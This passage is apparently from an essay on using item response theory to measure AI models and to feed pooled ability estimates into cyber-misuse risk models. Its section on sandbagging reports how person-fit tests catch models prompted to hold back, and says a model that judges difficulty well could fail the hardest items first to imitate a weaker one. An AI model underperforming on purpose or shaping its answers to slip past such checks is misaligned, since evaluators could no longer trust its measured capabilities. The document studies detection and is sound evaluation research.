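The last method does badly partly because it counts the strength of the AI models twice. A scaffold used mostly with strong models has a high average, and the method attributes that strength to the scaffold as well as to the models. The random-effects model avoids this mistake, but it was no more accurate than an average that ignores the scaffold. Its advantage here is that it also gives a standard error for each prediction.

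### Short tests and random subsets

The most common use of these predictions is to shorten benchmarks. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) offered versions of popular benchmarks with 100 examples for each part, along with item response tools for estimating the full score. Later methods choose the items adaptively.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* tests such methods on six safety benchmarks, with between 29 and 82 AI models each. The study estimated item parameters from all but ten of the models, then used the short test to rank those ten. Wherever a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full benchmark was attainable, adaptive testing reached it with at most a fifth of the items. On AIR-Bench 2024, about six of the 5,694 items were enough. Using the same reduced set of items for every model cut the number of items by 80% to 99.8%.

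A rank correlation of 0.90 is a modest standard for ten AI models. If the first and second models swapped places, the third and fourth did too, and so on down the ranking, the correlation would still be 0.94. A test that meets the standard can sort AI models into strong, middling and weak, but it may not identify the safer of two similar ones.

Random subsets of items are the natural comparison for adaptive testing, since they need no statistical model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the two on AI models that they had left out when fitting the items. With ten items, adaptive testing estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than a random subset. With 25 items the advantage was 4% to 21%, and with 50 items random subsets did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score over all eight, adaptive testing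 had less error at every length tested, and a random subset needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones. Fixed tests of 25 items also had less error than random ones, clearly for refusal strictness (0.047 against 0.062) but barely for contextual harm (0.065 against 0.067).

Random subsets probably catch up with adaptive tests on single benchmarks because their only error is sampling error, which shrinks as items are added. Adaptive tests have a second source of error in the estimated item difficulties and discriminations, and adding items from the same pool doesn't remove it. They also use their best items first, so later items add less information.

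A short test needs questions that differ in difficulty and discrimination. Truong and colleagues used 50 questions per benchmark to predict how AI models improve with more training computation. They wanted to judge, from smaller AI models alone, which of 25 mixtures of training data would give the best results in a larger one. They estimated the item parameters from five of the mixtures and tested the method on the other twenty. When it used answer probabilities, the method matched or beat conventional forecasts on seven of ten benchmarks. It found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They attribute this to the questions being nearly all alike in difficulty and discrimination, so few gave much information about any particular AI model.

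Published savings usually leave out the answers needed to estimate the item parameters. For a benchmark of 400 items, testing 100 AI models in full takes 40,000 answers. If a ten-item adaptive test then replaces a random subset of 50 items, it saves 40 answers per AI model, so it would have to be used on 1,000 more AI models to save as many answers as the estimation took. The calculation changes if a public leaderboard already provides the answers, or if each task is as expensive to run as an agent task. Bulut used item results that were already public and found that ability estimates from 25 adaptively chosen tasks correlated at 0.98 with those from all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For a new benchmark on which few AI models have been tested, a random subset is the better choice.

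## What if a model's answers do not show what it can do?

An item response model assumes that every result comes from a sincere attempt. If an AI model fails a task it could have completed, or passes one only because it has already seen the answer, the estimate of ability or difficulty will be wrong. An AI model may hold back on purpose (sandbagging), or it may have seen the test items in its training data (contamination). The evaluator may also have allowed it too little reasoning effort or too few tokens to show its full ability (weak elicitation).

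### Where the error goes

Each of these problems shifts the log-odds of success by some amount s, which is positive for contamination and negative for the other two. The Rasch model then becomes

log-odds of success = θ + s − b

The fit has no term for the shift s, so the shift changes one of the quantities the fit does estimate. If one AI model has the same shift on every item, its estimated ability is θ + s. If every AI model has the same shift on an item, the item's estimated difficulty is b − s.

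| Problem | If it affects one AI model | If it affects all AI models equally |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back | Ability too low | Difficulty too high |
| Contamination | Ability too high | Difficulty too low |
| Weak elicitation | Ability too low | Difficulty too high |

These errors can be large. Suppose a model would pass 60% of a group of long tasks, but a token limit cuts off half of the attempts that would have succeeded. Its pass rate falls to 30%, and its estimated ability falls by 1.25 units. If the evaluator applies the limit to every model, the ranking may still be right, but the tasks will look harder than they are. The predicted success rates will then be too low for anyone who uses a higher token limit.

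### Why widespread contamination is hard to see

Suppose an item has a true difficulty of 1, and seeing it in training adds 1.5 to the log-odds of success. If every AI model in the analysis has seen it, they all perform as if its difficulty were −0.5. The results still follow the Rasch curve, so none of them looks odd.

The error, caused by contamination of the other AI models, makes an AI model that hasn't seen such items look weaker than it is. If its true ability is 1, it passes half of them, but the fit estimates its ability at −0.5.

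Contamination is easier to detect when only some test-takers have seen the items. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016), in *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, simulated a leak using real results from 920 applicants to German medical schools. For 10% of the applicants, they changed most of the answers on 11 of the 80 items to correct ones. The estimated difficulty and discrimination of the leaked items fell, and results on those items became more correlated with each other than ability could explain. Together, these three signs identified all 11 leaked items and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. Detection became unreliable when fewer than 5% of applicants had seen the items, and the researchers note that it also gets harder when nearly everyone has.

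*BenchMarker* (2026) analyzed ten AI models' answers to multiple-choice benchmarks and found that contaminated items had lower difficulty and discrimination. But an item can also be easy for reasons other than contamination, and benchmarks seldom have results from before a leak to compare against, as Zimmermann and colleagues had.

Paraphrased questions can help detect memorisation, because an AI model that has memorised a question should do worse when the wording changes. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared answers to original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. Some paraphrases are harder than the originals, so they subtracted the drop in score of an AI model that they assumed had not been trained on the test questions. They tested the measure on AI models that other researchers had deliberately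 trained on those questions. These models did about 19 percentage points better on the original wording, while two models trained only on legitimate practice questions did no better on it.

Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public AI models by both sets of questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no AI model moved more than three places. This is reassuring about rankings, at least for these fairly old AI models, but success rates could still be inflated. Contamination shared by all the AI models, including the supposedly clean one, would raise every score without changing the order. The method also did not detect AI models trained on the paraphrases themselves, although a further comparison with newly written questions detected them.

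Wrong answer keys can also help find contamination, because a capable AI model that answers sincerely should disagree with a wrong key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* examined reward models, which are AI models that score other models' answers. One agreed with the key on 78% of the items the audit identified as mislabelled, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the results alone can't show which.

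### Person-fit statistics

A person-fit statistic measures how improbable an AI model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its estimated ability. An AI model that fails easy items but passes hard ones gets a low value, even if its total score is ordinary. The most common such statistic is l_z, which Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes in a form equivalent to

l_z = Σ(y − P)w / √(Σw²P(1 − P))

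Here y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, P is the expected chance of a pass, and w is the log-odds of P. In the Rasch model, w is θ − b. If the statistical model is right and the true ability is known, l_z roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so values below −1.645 occur about 5% of the time.

For example, suppose a test has five easy items of difficulty −2 and five hard items of difficulty 2. The four AI models in the table all passed five items, so the Rasch model gives each of them an ability of 0, with an 88% chance of passing each easy item and a 12% chance of passing each hard one.

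| Easy items passed | Hard items passed | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | −2.7 |
| 2 | 3 | −4.7 |

Each expected result, passing an easy item or failing a hard one, adds (1 − 0.88) × 2, or 0.24, to the top of the fraction. Each surprising result subtracts 1.76. The third AI model has six expected results and four surprising ones, so the top is −5.6. The bottom is √(10 × 4 × 0.105), or 2.05, so l_z is −2.7.

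In practice the true ability is unknown, and the estimate used in its place has been fitted to the same results, including the odd ones. Sinharay explains that l_z therefore varies less than the formula implies, so the usual cutoff flags too few test-takers. For the Rasch model, the correction subtracts (ΣwP(1 − P))²/ΣP(1 − P) from the sum under the square root. In the example this term is zero, because the items lie symmetrically around the estimated ability. If half the items had difficulty −2 and half −1, the correction would remove 89% of the variance, so without it even very odd patterns would seldom reach −1.645. If all the items were equally difficult, person fit could not detect odd patterns, because no item would be easier than another.

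A second problem is that sincere and insincere results usually go into the same fit. The more test-takers answer carelessly, the more the item estimates reflect their answers, and the less odd those answers look. Braeken and van Laar (2025), in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, call this calibration bias. Chen, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Two-Step Method Based on lz\*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents*, cite an earlier finding that a corrected version of l_z caught 96% of low-effort test-takers when they made up 10% of the group, but only 76% when they made up 30%. To reduce this bias, Braeken and van Laar fit two groups at once, one that answers sincerely and one that answers at random, and estimate the probability that each test-taker belongs to each. This works only if the analyst can specify what insincere answers look like, and an AI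 model that holds back need not answer at random.

A low value of l_z also doesn't prove intent. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave medical questions to 71 AI models without telling any of them to hold back. Among the 15 weakest, four did better on some harder group of items than on an easier one. One of the four, a model specialised in programming, passed 9.6% of the easy items and 13.7% of the medium ones. The researchers suggest that such models respond to the surface form of a question, but leave the cause open. Strict scoring may have contributed, since answers in the wrong format counted as failures.

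### Testing the tests for holding back

In their study of safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person fit on AI models that they had instructed to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation. They used 196 HarmBench items, where refusals count as passes. The models were therefore hiding how readily they would normally comply, and their measured "ability" went up. If a model hid a dangerous skill, its estimated ability would go down instead.

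Some AI models received the instruction for every item. Others applied it only to the kind of harmful request they normally refused least often, or only to items that contained a trigger phrase. The researchers set the cutoff for l_z so that it flagged 10% of 171 AI models without the instruction.

| Where the AI model changed its behaviour | Flagged by person fit |
|---|---|
| One kind of request | 90% (28 of 31 runs) |
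| Items with a trigger phrase | 97% (29 of 30 runs) |
| Every item | 35% (11 of 31 runs) |

Person fit works badly in the last case because an AI model that changes its behaviour everywhere can look like an ordinary one of different ability, and the shift s is then counted as part of θ. To find such cases, the researchers re-estimated ability from 40 items and compared the result with the AI model's earlier estimate. This detected 84% of the uniform cases, in which the typical shift was 1.69 units. Together, the two tests detected 94% to 97% of the runs in each group.

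The comparison requires an earlier estimate made when the AI model was behaving normally. An AI model that has held back since its first evaluation would show no shift, and neither would a new one. False alarms are also a problem. If two in every hundred AI models held back selectively, person fit would probably flag both, along with about ten others that had not held back.

The larger limitation is that the researchers prompted these AI models to underperform rather than training them to. They don't claim that the tests would catch a model trained to evade them. A model that can judge difficulty well could fail the hardest items first and match a weaker model's pattern of right and wrong answers almost exactly.

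Scoring below chance on a multiple-choice test is another sign of deliberate underperformance, and neuropsychologists use it to detect patients who feign memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 is about 3.5 standard deviations lower, which suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models told to underperform. They tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so the test would have missed them.

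### Capability and propensity

Several of these problems come from treating what an AI model tends to do as part of what it can do. A capability is what a model can do when it tries, while a propensity is a systematic tendency in its behaviour, such as how readily it refuses, deceives or takes risks. If a model refuses to write an exploit and the evaluator records a failure, the ability estimate falls, although the model may be able to write one. Two models of equal ability can also differ greatly in how often they deceive, so a capability score doesn't measure propensity.

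Propensities may also need a differently shaped curve. In the item response models described so far, a higher θ always makes success more likely. That suits HarmBench, where a stricter AI model always scores better. It does not suit a test that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful, where the best AI model is neither very strict nor very permissive.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each item an ideal band with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

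P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the propensity, σ is the S-shaped curve, and A makes the chance of success 100% in the middle of the band. The slope a is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance near 50% at each limit for most bands. Without an upper limit, the formula reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model.

One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is the correct choice because it is worth the most on average, $15. On a scale of risk aversion, the item's ideal band runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, the formula gives an AI model a 100% chance of choosing correctly at −1, 54% at either limit, and only 4% at −5 or 3. The reckless model at −5 takes the 1% chance of $500, and the timid model at 3 takes the certain $10.

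If an analyst fitted the two-parameter model to AI models with abilities of −5, −1 and 3, the best fit would be a flat line at 36%, because the first and last succeed equally rarely. The item would appear to have no discrimination, although it separates AI models of moderate ability from those at either extreme very well.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push twelve AI models towards or away from four propensities, including risk aversion and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. For most combinations of AI model and propensity, the propensity estimates followed the prompts closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. They also tested whether knowing how items draw on propensities helps predict which items an AI model will pass. Adding this information to capability information raised the AUC by 0.019 on average on benchmarks left out of the fitting, but the gain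 was close to zero on new items from benchmarks included in the fitting.

These gains are small, but the researchers expect propensities to matter more in long agent tasks and social settings, which they did not test. Their method also relies on a language model to set each item's band from written rubrics, so errors in the bands cause errors in the measured propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more propensities and again uses system prompts to shift the AI model along each scale.

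## How can a pooled estimate supply a probability in a risk model?

A pooled estimate is an ability or difficulty estimated from the results of many AI models and tasks together. It can supply a probability in a risk model in three ways. Experts can use an AI model's estimated ability to judge how likely an attack is to succeed with the model's help. If part of the attack resembles tasks used in evaluations, its probability of success can come directly from the model's predicted success rate on those tasks. For a new AI model, evaluators can also use the predicted rate as a prior and update it with a few trials.

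No published risk model appears to use item response estimates in any of these ways yet. Anthropic's capability index comes from an item response model, but the company uses it to judge the pace of progress, not to calculate the probability of harm. The closest work is a set of cyber risk models from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Probabilities in these models depend on benchmark results, but not on an estimated ability.

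### SaferAI's method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into parameters that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the parameters for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, such as benchmarks.
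5. Ask experts how the parameters would change as AI models do better on those indicators.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution for the total harm.

For an attack, the total is a product of four factors:

harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. If either of two techniques would complete a step, and they succeed independently with chances p and q, the step's chance of success is p + q − pq.

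A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine scenarios. These range from phishing by a lone amateur to espionage by a leading state, and include ransomware, denial-of-service attacks and sabotage of electricity networks. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 objectives, such as gaining access to a network, moving through it and copying data out.

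The values for attackers without AI come from incident reports, industry statistics and expert review. SaferAI tested the review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities a reviewer had to check, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is reassuring about gross errors, although the test involved only one reviewer.

SaferAI chose two benchmarks of 40 tasks each as its key risk indicators. Cybench consists of challenges from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. Each parameter that changes with AI capability depends on one of these benchmarks. In an earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had asked experts to estimate probabilities from information about Cybench.

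### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the parameters for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they estimated the parameter assuming that attackers had an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. With ten parameters and five levels of capability, each expert had 50 values to estimate. For each value, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed and revised their answers.

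This takes too much expert time to repeat for every scenario. SaferAI simulated the experts for the other eight by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and asking it to answer as each of them.

SaferAI fitted a distribution to each answer and combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a value for every parameter, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution for the total. Each draw uses a single expert's answers, so if an expert expects AI to help a lot with several steps, those high estimates stay together.

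In the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, sometimes more than ten times as large. Multiplying the estimates can produce such a gap. If one group's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each 70% lower, its total is 97% lower, even if both groups agree on the chance of success.

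The human experts also disagreed with one another, more about quantities than about probabilities. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average should probably give a wide range. Murray and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance of their best guess from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a value that was a third of the estimate for attackers without AI, and another gave the same value at every level of capability.

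In seven of the nine scenarios, modelled expected harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, it was lower. The simulated experts' reasons were that current AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the reduction came from their ranges for attackers with AI, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those for attackers without it. For example, if the most likely damage is $1 million and the limits are $0.5 million and $10 million, the mean is $2.4 million under the distribution that SaferAI uses for quantities. Lowering the upper limit to $2 million reduces the mean to $1.1 million without changing the most likely value.

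SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact figures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a further concern about simulated experts as circularity: the systems that estimate the risk are of the same kind as those being assessed, and more capable ones might recognise the purpose of the questions and bias their answers.

### A sharp cut-off and a gradual curve

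SaferAI's question to experts is based on the assumption that there is a sharp limit to what an AI model can do. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define the hardest task a model can solve as one it completes more than nine times out of ten. Under this assumption, the model can also solve every easier task but mostly fails at harder ones.

In an item response model, the success rate declines gradually as tasks get harder. Under the Rasch model, an AI model that passes a task 90% of the time has an ability 2.2 units above the task's difficulty. If 40 tasks cover 8 units of difficulty evenly, neighbouring tasks are about 0.2 units apart. The AI model then passes the next harder task 88% of the time, and its success rate doesn't drop below 50% until the eleventh harder task. For the success rate to fall from 90% to 50% between neighbouring tasks, the discrimination would have to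 be about 11, far above realistic values. The five tasks that experts see are about 2 units apart in this example, but the AI model would still pass the next one 55% of the time.

The supposed limit also depends heavily on its definition. The cyber report defines it as the hardest task that an AI model can complete in a single attempt. Suppose the 40 tasks have difficulties from −4 to 4 and the AI model has an ability of 0. It has a 90% success rate only on tasks easier than −2.2. But if it attempts every task once, the hardest one it passes will typically have a difficulty of about 1.7, because it has many chances to pass a hard task by luck.

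In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, plots an AI model's success rate against task difficulty as a gradual curve. It defines the AI model's "capability level" as the difficulty at which the curve crosses a set threshold, such as 10%, and acknowledges that reducing the curve to one number loses information. In the Rasch model, the 10% point is 4.4 units above the 90% point, so the same AI model could have very different capability levels under Irregular's definition and SaferAI's.

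AI models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. SaferAI had to choose a single Cybench task to represent Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the benchmark. An item response estimate makes this choice unnecessary, because it gives a chance of success for every task.

### Estimated ability as an indicator for experts

The smallest change to SaferAI's method would be to replace the hardest solved task with estimated ability. An evaluator would choose perhaps five values of ability and describe to the experts the results expected at each. For example, an AI model of ability 0 passes 90% of tasks at one level of difficulty, 50% at a harder level and 10% at an even harder one. The experts would then estimate each parameter at each value of ability, and the analyst would interpolate between their estimates.

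SaferAI's risk models can already take a pooled estimate as an input. Each model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity has a distribution that depends on the quantities pointing to it. The benchmark result is at the start of the network and can itself be a distribution, although SaferAI fixed it at one level at a time in the published results. An analyst can replace it with a posterior distribution for ability and average the experts' answers over that distribution. Suppose experts put a step's chance of success at 5% for ability 0, 20% for ability 1 and 50% for ability 2, and the posterior gives these abilities probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The average chance is about 24%, slightly more than the 20% for ability 1.

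Estimating a single ability from many benchmarks would also let a parameter depend on all of them without multiplying the questions for experts. SaferAI makes each parameter depend on only one benchmark because each additional one multiplies the number of questions. Two benchmarks with five levels each have 25 combinations of results, and three have 125, but a single ability would still need only five levels. Murray and colleagues name latent variable models, the wider family that includes item response models, as future work for this purpose. A single ability estimate would also help with saturated benchmarks such as Cybench, where scores have reached about 93%, because harder benchmarks can extend the common scale.

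Expert judgement is the only practical option for parameters that no test resembles, such as the number of attackers. A related proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), also uses a Bayesian network. Its evidence includes benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model cause harm.

The approach assumes that AI models with the same estimated ability give attackers the same help. That is doubtful for a general index, since AI models with equal index values can score 40% and 73% on the same benchmark. An ability estimated from cyber tasks would be safer. The approach also assumes that experts can use test results to estimate the success of real attacks, which Jackson and colleagues consider difficult because evaluations and risk models measure different things. Finally, the scale has to stay fixed, because if adding new AI models shifts the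 zero point, the answers experts gave for an ability of 1 will apply to the wrong AI models.

### Success rates as direct probabilities

If a test closely resembles a step of an attack, or the whole attack, the analyst may not need experts to translate the result into a probability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach without a pooled estimate. It uses results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and divides the number of complete attacks by the number of attempts.

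| AI model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks | Probability used | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | below 0.05 | 0 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.88 |

The intervals in the last column follow from the number of attempts, if the attempts are independent. Ten attempts leave the rates very uncertain, particularly for Opus 4.6, whose true rate could be several times the 5% limit that Anterola and colleagues assume. Anterola and colleagues give a similarly wide interval for GPT-5.5, but they calculate harm from single values.

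A pooled estimate would use more of the evidence. The probability of a step would be the Rasch model's chance of success, averaged over the posterior distributions of the AI model's ability and the step's difficulty. This combines results on the simulated attack with results on other cyber tasks, and it predicts success for AI models that nobody has run on the simulation. The estimate can also use partial progress. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and GPT-4o, with a smaller token budget, only 1.7, yet neither completed the attack. But an analyst can't simply treat the 32 steps as separate items, because an AI model reaches each step only after completing the earlier ones.

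The direct approach assumes that the step is as hard as the test and that attackers have a similar scaffold and token budget. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when the token limit rises from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. A probability from this test therefore applies only to attackers who use about as many tokens as the evaluators did. It may also not carry over to real networks, which differ from simulated ones in ways such as having active defenders.

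The choice of method can change the estimated probability considerably. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied the step probabilities from SaferAI's ransomware scenario and got about 0.084 for a complete attack, compared with 0.60 for Mythos Preview on the simulation. The figures are for different attacks on different targets, so they don't contradict each other. But an analyst who needs a probability for a similar attack could defend either figure as a starting point, and the choice would change the estimated harm by a factor of about seven.

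### A prior for a new AI model

When a new AI model appears, evaluators may have time for only a few attempts at an expensive task. They can start from a prediction based on the model's other results and update it with those attempts.

If the task has difficulty 2 and the new AI model's ability has a posterior distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the predicted chance of success is about 16%. The table shows how five attempts would change this prediction.

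| Result | Success rate in the trials | Updated prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 25% |

This is partial pooling again, with a prior that carries about as much weight as seven or eight attempts. The results also change the estimate of ability, which changes the predictions for other tasks.

The prior has to be wide enough to allow for the new AI model's particular strengths and weaknesses on this kind of task, as well as the uncertainty about its general ability. If it leaves out those strengths and weaknesses, it will pull the updated estimate too far towards the prediction when a result is exceptional. An evaluator can estimate the right width by comparing earlier AI models' predicted and actual results on similar tasks. This assumes that the new AI model is no more unusual than the earlier ones, which a new training method could make false. It also assumes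 that the AI model makes a sincere attempt in each trial.

### Averaging over uncertainty

A risk model needs the whole posterior distribution because the chance of passing at the average ability can differ from the average chance of passing. With the same numbers, the chance of passing a step of difficulty 2 is 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 0.12, at the average ability of 0, but 0.155 when averaged over the posterior. The average is higher because the curve gets steeper as ability rises towards the difficulty. An ability of 1 raises the chance by 0.15, to 0.27, while an ability of −1 lowers it by only 0.07, to 0.05.

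For easy steps, uncertainty has the opposite effect. If the step's difficulty is −2, the chance of success at the average ability is 0.88, but the chance averaged over all possible abilities is about 0.84. Using only the best estimate of ability therefore makes hard steps look too hard and easy steps too easy. Dangerous tasks at the limit of an AI model's ability are hard steps, so this error understates their risk.

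### Why shared uncertainty raises the risk of a chain

The effect is much larger when an attack needs several steps that depend on the same ability. Suppose there are three steps, all of difficulty 2, and their results are independent once ability is known. There are three ways to calculate the chance of completing them all:

| Calculation | One step | All three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Use the average ability | 0.119 | 0.0017 |
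| Average the chance for each step, then multiply | 0.155 | 0.004 |
| Multiply the three chances at each ability, then average | 0.155 | 0.014 |

Only the last is correct. A single AI model attempts all three steps, so if it is better than expected, it is better at every step. Multiplying the averages treats the steps as if a separate AI model, with its own unknown ability, attempted each one.

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same answer. Before the attack, the chance of passing the first step is 0.155. A success is evidence of high ability, so the chance of passing the second step rises to 0.26. After two successes, the chance of passing the third is 0.35. Their product is 0.014.

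About four-fifths of this probability comes from abilities above 1, although there is only a 16% chance that the ability is that high. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the upper end of the posterior, where the data provide the least information and the choice of prior matters most.

More testing reduces the gap between the second and third calculations. If the standard deviation of ability is 0.5, they give 0.0021 and 0.0036. If it is 0.14, the median standard error that Bulut reports for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, the two results differ by less than 5%. But the analyst may be just as unsure how much harder the real steps are than the tested ones. If the same error affects all three steps, this uncertainty raises the calculated chance of completing the chain in the same way, and testing the AI model on more benchmark tasks won't remove it.

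When the steps are alternatives, assuming independence overstates the probability instead. If any one of the three steps would be enough, the assumption gives a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. The correct figure is 36%, because an AI model that fails at one method is likely to fail at the others.

SaferAI accounts for some of this dependence by asking experts for each step's chance of success given success in the previous step. In the example, an expert who reasoned correctly from the previous success alone would answer 0.155, 0.26 and 0.26. These multiply to 0.010, which is closer to the correct answer than 0.004. The experts also assume a fixed level of AI capability, so the common ability should explain less of the variation between steps. If the benchmark result became a distribution, the simulation would have to draw it once for the whole attack. It would also have to draw the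 Cybench and BountyBench results together, which would happen automatically if a single ability determined both.

Dependence also affects the other parameters. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more people may attempt them. If the number of attackers doubled with each unit of ability, the expected number of successful attacks in the three-step example would be about three times the product of the average number of attackers and the average chance of success. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out this relationship.

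Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independent parameters, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. One reason is that a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs, and experts would struggle to estimate a correlation for each. An analyst who instead relates each parameter to a common ability needs only ten relationships, but must assume that this ability explains all the dependence among the parameters.

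Uncertainty about ability also affects yearly totals differently from variation between targets. Suppose attackers attempt the three-step attack 1,000 times in a year, with 14 expected successes in either case. If the chance of success varies because some targets are better defended than others, the differences largely average out and the total will usually be close to 14. Uncertainty about the AI model's true ability doesn't average out. The most likely outcome is then a few successes, but there is a 5% chance of 70 or more. A decision-maker who saw only the average couldn't tell a fairly predictable loss from a small chance of a very large one.

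### Should experts judge the harm directly?

One critic of SaferAI's method argues that experts should estimate the total harm directly. An evaluator would show them the AI model and everything learned from testing it, then ask how much damage it is likely to do in a year. The experts would have far more information than two benchmark results provide. They could also allow for effects that a product of fixed factors leaves out. For example, profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences and governments to intervene.

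SaferAI replies that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agreed on them more readily. It points to studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which detailed questions produced better estimates than a single broad one, though it accepts that the results may not apply to AI risk. Experts who answer a broad question may also have different attacks in mind, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. And an overall figure doesn't show which step contributes most to the risk, which defenders need to know.

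The critic answers that agreement on narrow questions does little to support the method. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and a fixed formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI concedes that the gains from narrow questions may be lost when it combines the answers, and that its fixed picture of attack and defence is probably the largest weakness. It plans to add other indicators, such as simulated networks, and would like to collect both kinds of estimate to check each against the other.

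Neither side has shown that its estimates match real losses. The objection is most persuasive for the number of attackers and the damage. Both depend on how people react, and SaferAI's human and simulated experts were furthest apart on them. The objection is weaker for technical steps that evaluators can test, because a measured success rate is better evidence than an impression of the AI model. Experts who estimate the total directly can also use pooled estimates, but they still have to combine them. Multiplying a 16% chance of success at each of three steps gives a 0.4% chance of completing all three, and few people would guess that this is too low by a factor of more than three.

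## Do the estimates hold for harder tasks, stronger models and real use?

A risk model often requires an estimate of the chance of success on a task nobody has tested. Most evidence that item response models predict well comes from predicting hidden results in an existing table, where other AI models had already tried the same items. The estimates are less reliable when the task is harder or entirely new, when the AI model is stronger than earlier ones, or when the target is a real organisation.

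### Tests that every AI model passes or fails

If an AI model passes every item, its results set a lower limit on its ability but no upper limit. Suppose it passes ten items of difficulty 0, and the Rasch model holds. An AI model of ability 1.05 would do this only 5% of the time, so the true ability is probably higher. But an AI model of ability 5 would pass all ten 94% of the time, and one of ability 10 almost always, so an evaluator can't distinguish these two abilities from the results. Passing forty such items raises the lower limit to 2.55, but an upper limit requires items hard enough that the AI model fails some of them.

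Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the same problem in cyber evaluations. Benchmarks that the best AI models nearly always pass can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level, or compare weaker models, but they are much less useful for finding the limits of the strongest models' abilities.

If every AI model fails an item, the results set a lower limit on its difficulty but no upper limit, so the prior distribution determines the estimate. Suppose twenty AI models of ability 0 all fail an item, and the prior for its difficulty is a normal distribution centred on 0. The table shows what the fit predicts for a new AI model of ability 3.

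| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable difficulty | Predicted success of the new AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 70% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 46% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 30% |

Every row uses the same data, so the choice of prior alone changes the prediction from 30% to 70%. This is why Liu and colleagues left out the cybersecurity challenges that no AI model had solved.

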